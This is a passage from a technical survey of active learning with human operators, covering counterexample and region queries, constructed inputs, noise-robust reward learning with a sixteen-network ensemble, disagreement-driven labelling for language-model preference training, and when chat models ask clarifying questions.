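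*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), on teaching robots through comparisons, drops the assumption that a person answers every question in the same way. Before each question, the robot predicts which features of the behaviour the person will pay attention to and sets a number for how strongly each feature influences the answer. It aims its questions at features that earlier evidence left unclear. If the prediction is wrong, the robot misreads the answer.

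### Asking for a counterexample

An operator can find mistakes that all the learner's remaining hypotheses share, if the learner asks for them. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) let the learner make this request as well as ordinary label requests. The operator must return an example that every remaining hypothesis gets wrong, or report that there is none. They have in mind an editor who monitors a hate speech filter and spots an obvious case that it missed.

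Their learner has a series of hypothesis classes, each more complex than the one before. It starts with the simplest and repeats these steps:

1. It asks for a counterexample to all the hypotheses in the current class that fit the known labels.
2. If the person finds one, the class is too simple, and the learner moves to the first class that fits all the known labels.
3. If there is none, the learner halves its target error, or stops if the target is already small enough.
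4. It runs CAL on the hypotheses that remain.

Suppose the simplest class contains only brightness thresholds. A picture of an American tank in full sun is a counterexample to all of them, so the learner moves to a class that accounts for the type of tank. Counterexamples also help with intervals, for which a learner that can only request labels needs about 1/ε of them in the worst case. If the first class contains only the all-negative rule, the first counterexample is a point inside the interval. The disagreement coefficient of the intervals that contain this point is at most 4, compared with about 1/ε before, and the number of labels grows only like a power of log(1/ε).

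For a union of three intervals and ε = 0.001, the learner asks for at most 13 counterexamples. In general, the limit is the position of the right class in the series plus log₂(1/ε).

The guarantee depends on the person finding a counterexample whenever one exists, because the learner accepts an answer of "none" as true. To search well, the person needs to know what the remaining hypotheses predict. Taylor and colleagues found these results promising but thought people might need more transparent hypotheses for more complex systems.

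### Questions about whole regions

A person who sees two possible meanings in a set of examples would normally ask in words which one was intended. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) studies a formal version of such questions. The learner describes a region of inputs and asks whether all its examples in that region have a particular label. In the tank example, it could ask whether every tank photographed in sunshine is Soviet.

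When an unknown straight line separates + points from − points in the plane, the learner first draws two lines that divide its n points into four parts, each with about a quarter of the points. The unknown line can cross each of these lines at most once, so it misses at least one part entirely, and all the points in that part have the same label. For each part, the learner asks whether all the points are + and whether all are −. At most eight questions therefore label about a quarter of the points, and the learner repeats the procedure on the rest.

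For a million points, this takes about 50 rounds, or about 400 questions in total. If the points lie on a circle, a learner that can only ask for single labels may need to ask for all one million.

Kontonis and colleagues prove that, for any class of VC dimension d, on the order of d log n region questions are enough to label n points, using regions from a family of VC dimension at most 6d. For some classes, if the family's VC dimension is at most (d − 2)/3, the number of questions grows like a power of n. A system with a complicated hypothesis class may therefore have to ask its operator about complicated regions.

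The answers must also be exact. If the operator says that all 250,000 pictures in a region show American tanks and one of them doesn't, the learner mislabels that picture and never queries it.

### Questions about constructed examples

A system could also create an input for the operator to label. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a learner might synthesise a picture of an American tank on a sunny day, although they think it more realistic to pick one from a large collection of unlabelled pictures. Wang and Dughmi compare the two options in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026). For straight lines in the plane, constructing inputs reduces the worst-case number of labels from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). For intervals it makes no difference, because a tiny interval is just as hard to find either way.

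Lines are different because they also divide the space outside the data. A line at distance 0.99 from the centre of a circle of radius 1 cuts off only 4.5 per cent of the circumference, but it cuts off 49.7 per cent of a concentric circle of radius 100. A learner that queries points on the large circle finds both labels almost at once and can then locate the line by binary search. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, point out that querying such distant points is fragile, because even tiny amounts of noise can make the answers useless.

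They study flat separators in d dimensions with inputs from a Gaussian distribution. Choosing from a pool saves little over passive learning unless the pool is exponentially large in d. Their own learner, which constructs inputs, needs on the order of

1/ε + d · polylog(1/ε) labels,

compared with d/ε for passive learning. With d = 100 and ε = 0.001, and taking the last factor as log₂(1/ε), that is about 2,000 labels instead of 100,000. The learner tolerates arbitrary noise, but its error may be a constant multiple of the best error rate, plus ε. Most of the 1/ε term pays for finding examples of the rarer label, and Diakonikolas and colleagues show that it disappears if somebody supplies a few of these.

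The assumption that the operator answers reliably is weakest for constructed inputs. Wang and Dughmi note that such inputs may be unnatural or hard to interpret, like the patterns of medium brightness in Yudkowsky's example.

### A reward learner with sixteen networks

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the disagreement rule to reward learning for simulated robots. Each hypothesis is a reward function, defined by the weights of a neural network that scores behaviour. The method keeps the reward functions that are consistent with all of a person's answers so far. It asks the person to compare two pieces of robot motion only if some of the remaining reward functions score one higher and some the other.

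For this idealised version, in which every answer is correct, Xie and colleagues bound the number of questions and show that the bound is of the same order as CAL's. As with CAL, one false answer permanently eliminates the true reward function. To guard against this, they collect answers in batches of ten and keep any reward function that agrees with enough of each batch. If they allow for 20 per cent false answers, they keep those that agree with at least eight of the ten.

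The program they ran can't store every reward function that fits the labels, so it trains 16 networks and measures how evenly they split over a pair of motions. If *a* of the networks rate one motion higher, the score is 4*a*(16 − *a*)/16². The program queries the operator only if the score exceeds 0.75, which requires at least five networks in the minority.

In the tests, a program that knew the true reward gave the answers, and some were then reversed at random. The next table shows the average score over five runs of teaching a simulated figure to walk. A planner that used the true reward scored 473.

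| False answers | Earlier method | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 444 | 459 |
| 10% | 421 | 441 |
| 20% | 402 | 447 |
| 30% | 277 | 417 |

With no false answers, the two methods did about equally well across the three tasks of this type, and the earlier one did slightly better at balancing a pole. The advantage in the last rows is partly because Xie and colleagues set the allowance for false answers to the actual rate. The result hardly changed when they allowed for 30 per cent and the actual rate was 20 per cent, but it dropped sharply with no allowance.

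The bound on the number of questions does not apply to the program, because sixteen networks are a small sample of the reward functions that fit and the pairs of motions come from a planner that changes as the networks learn. Even if it did apply, a neural network's VC dimension is so large that the bound would be useless. The protection against false answers holds only if no batch contains more of them than the allowance. If a person errs independently on 20 per cent of questions, more than two of ten answers are wrong in about a third of batches. The true reward function then has only about a 2 per cent chance of surviving ten batches, although reward functions close to it may survive.

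### Language models that decide when to ask

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses disagreement to reduce the number of outside labels needed to train language models on preferences. For each prompt, the language model generates 20 responses, and each member of an ensemble of reward models votes for the best one. If the votes are widely spread, the method requests a label from an outside source. Otherwise, the ensemble supplies the label. The ensemble is trained only on the outside labels, because it could otherwise reinforce its own mistakes.

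They compared AERO with SEA, the closest earlier method, and with online DPO, which requests a label for every prompt. The scores are the percentage of comparisons each trained model won in a standard test with an automated judge, corrected for response length.

| Model | Labels: AERO | Labels: SEA | Labels: online DPO | Score: AERO | Score: SEA | Score: online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
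| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 31,500 | 45,300 | 64,000 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 27,300 | 45,300 | 64,000 | 11.7 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 18,300 | 27,300 | 38,400 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

AERO used 30 to 40 per cent fewer labels than SEA and scored about the same or slightly better. A control on the smaller Llama model sent the same share of prompts to the outside source but chose them at random. AERO did better than this control at every label budget, so the choice of prompts mattered as well as their number. The results for the largest model come from a single run.

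No bound on the number of labels carries over to AERO, because AERO sets its threshold separately for each batch of prompts, splitting the batch into a group with high disagreement and one with low disagreement. It therefore keeps requesting labels even if disagreement falls everywhere. For Qwen, AERO requested labels for about 53 per cent of prompts in the first fifth of training and about 47 per cent in the last two fifths, whereas CAL's share would have fallen towards zero. Agreement is also weaker evidence in AERO than in CAL, because the ensemble contains only a few of the reward models that would fit the data.

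AERO also discards pairs of responses when its reward models are, on average, close to undecided. Zhu and Nowak's learner similarly does not request labels that are nearly coin flips. If people supplied the labels, this rule could exclude questions on which their opinions are divided. Singhal and colleagues did not test this, since their outside source was another reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question. They name noisy or human feedback as future work.

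Chat systems face a similar decision when a user's question is ambiguous. One prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) resembles a disagreement rule. It instructs a language model to ask for clarification if at least two plausible readings of the question lead to different answers that the model can reliably give. The readings take the place of hypotheses, but the model has to generate them itself, and it can't ask about a reading it doesn't generate.

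The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) lists its hypotheses about what the user means. For each possible question, it simulates how a user with each meaning would reply, then scores the question by how useful those replies would be. The agent is closer to an aggressive learner than to CAL, because it compares several questions before asking one.

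Without such additions, language models seldom ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that the models tested typically answered more than 95 per cent of the time, and that 80 to 95 per cent of their responses contained neither a refusal nor a clarifying question. The same models could often recognise that a question was ambiguous when asked to judge this.
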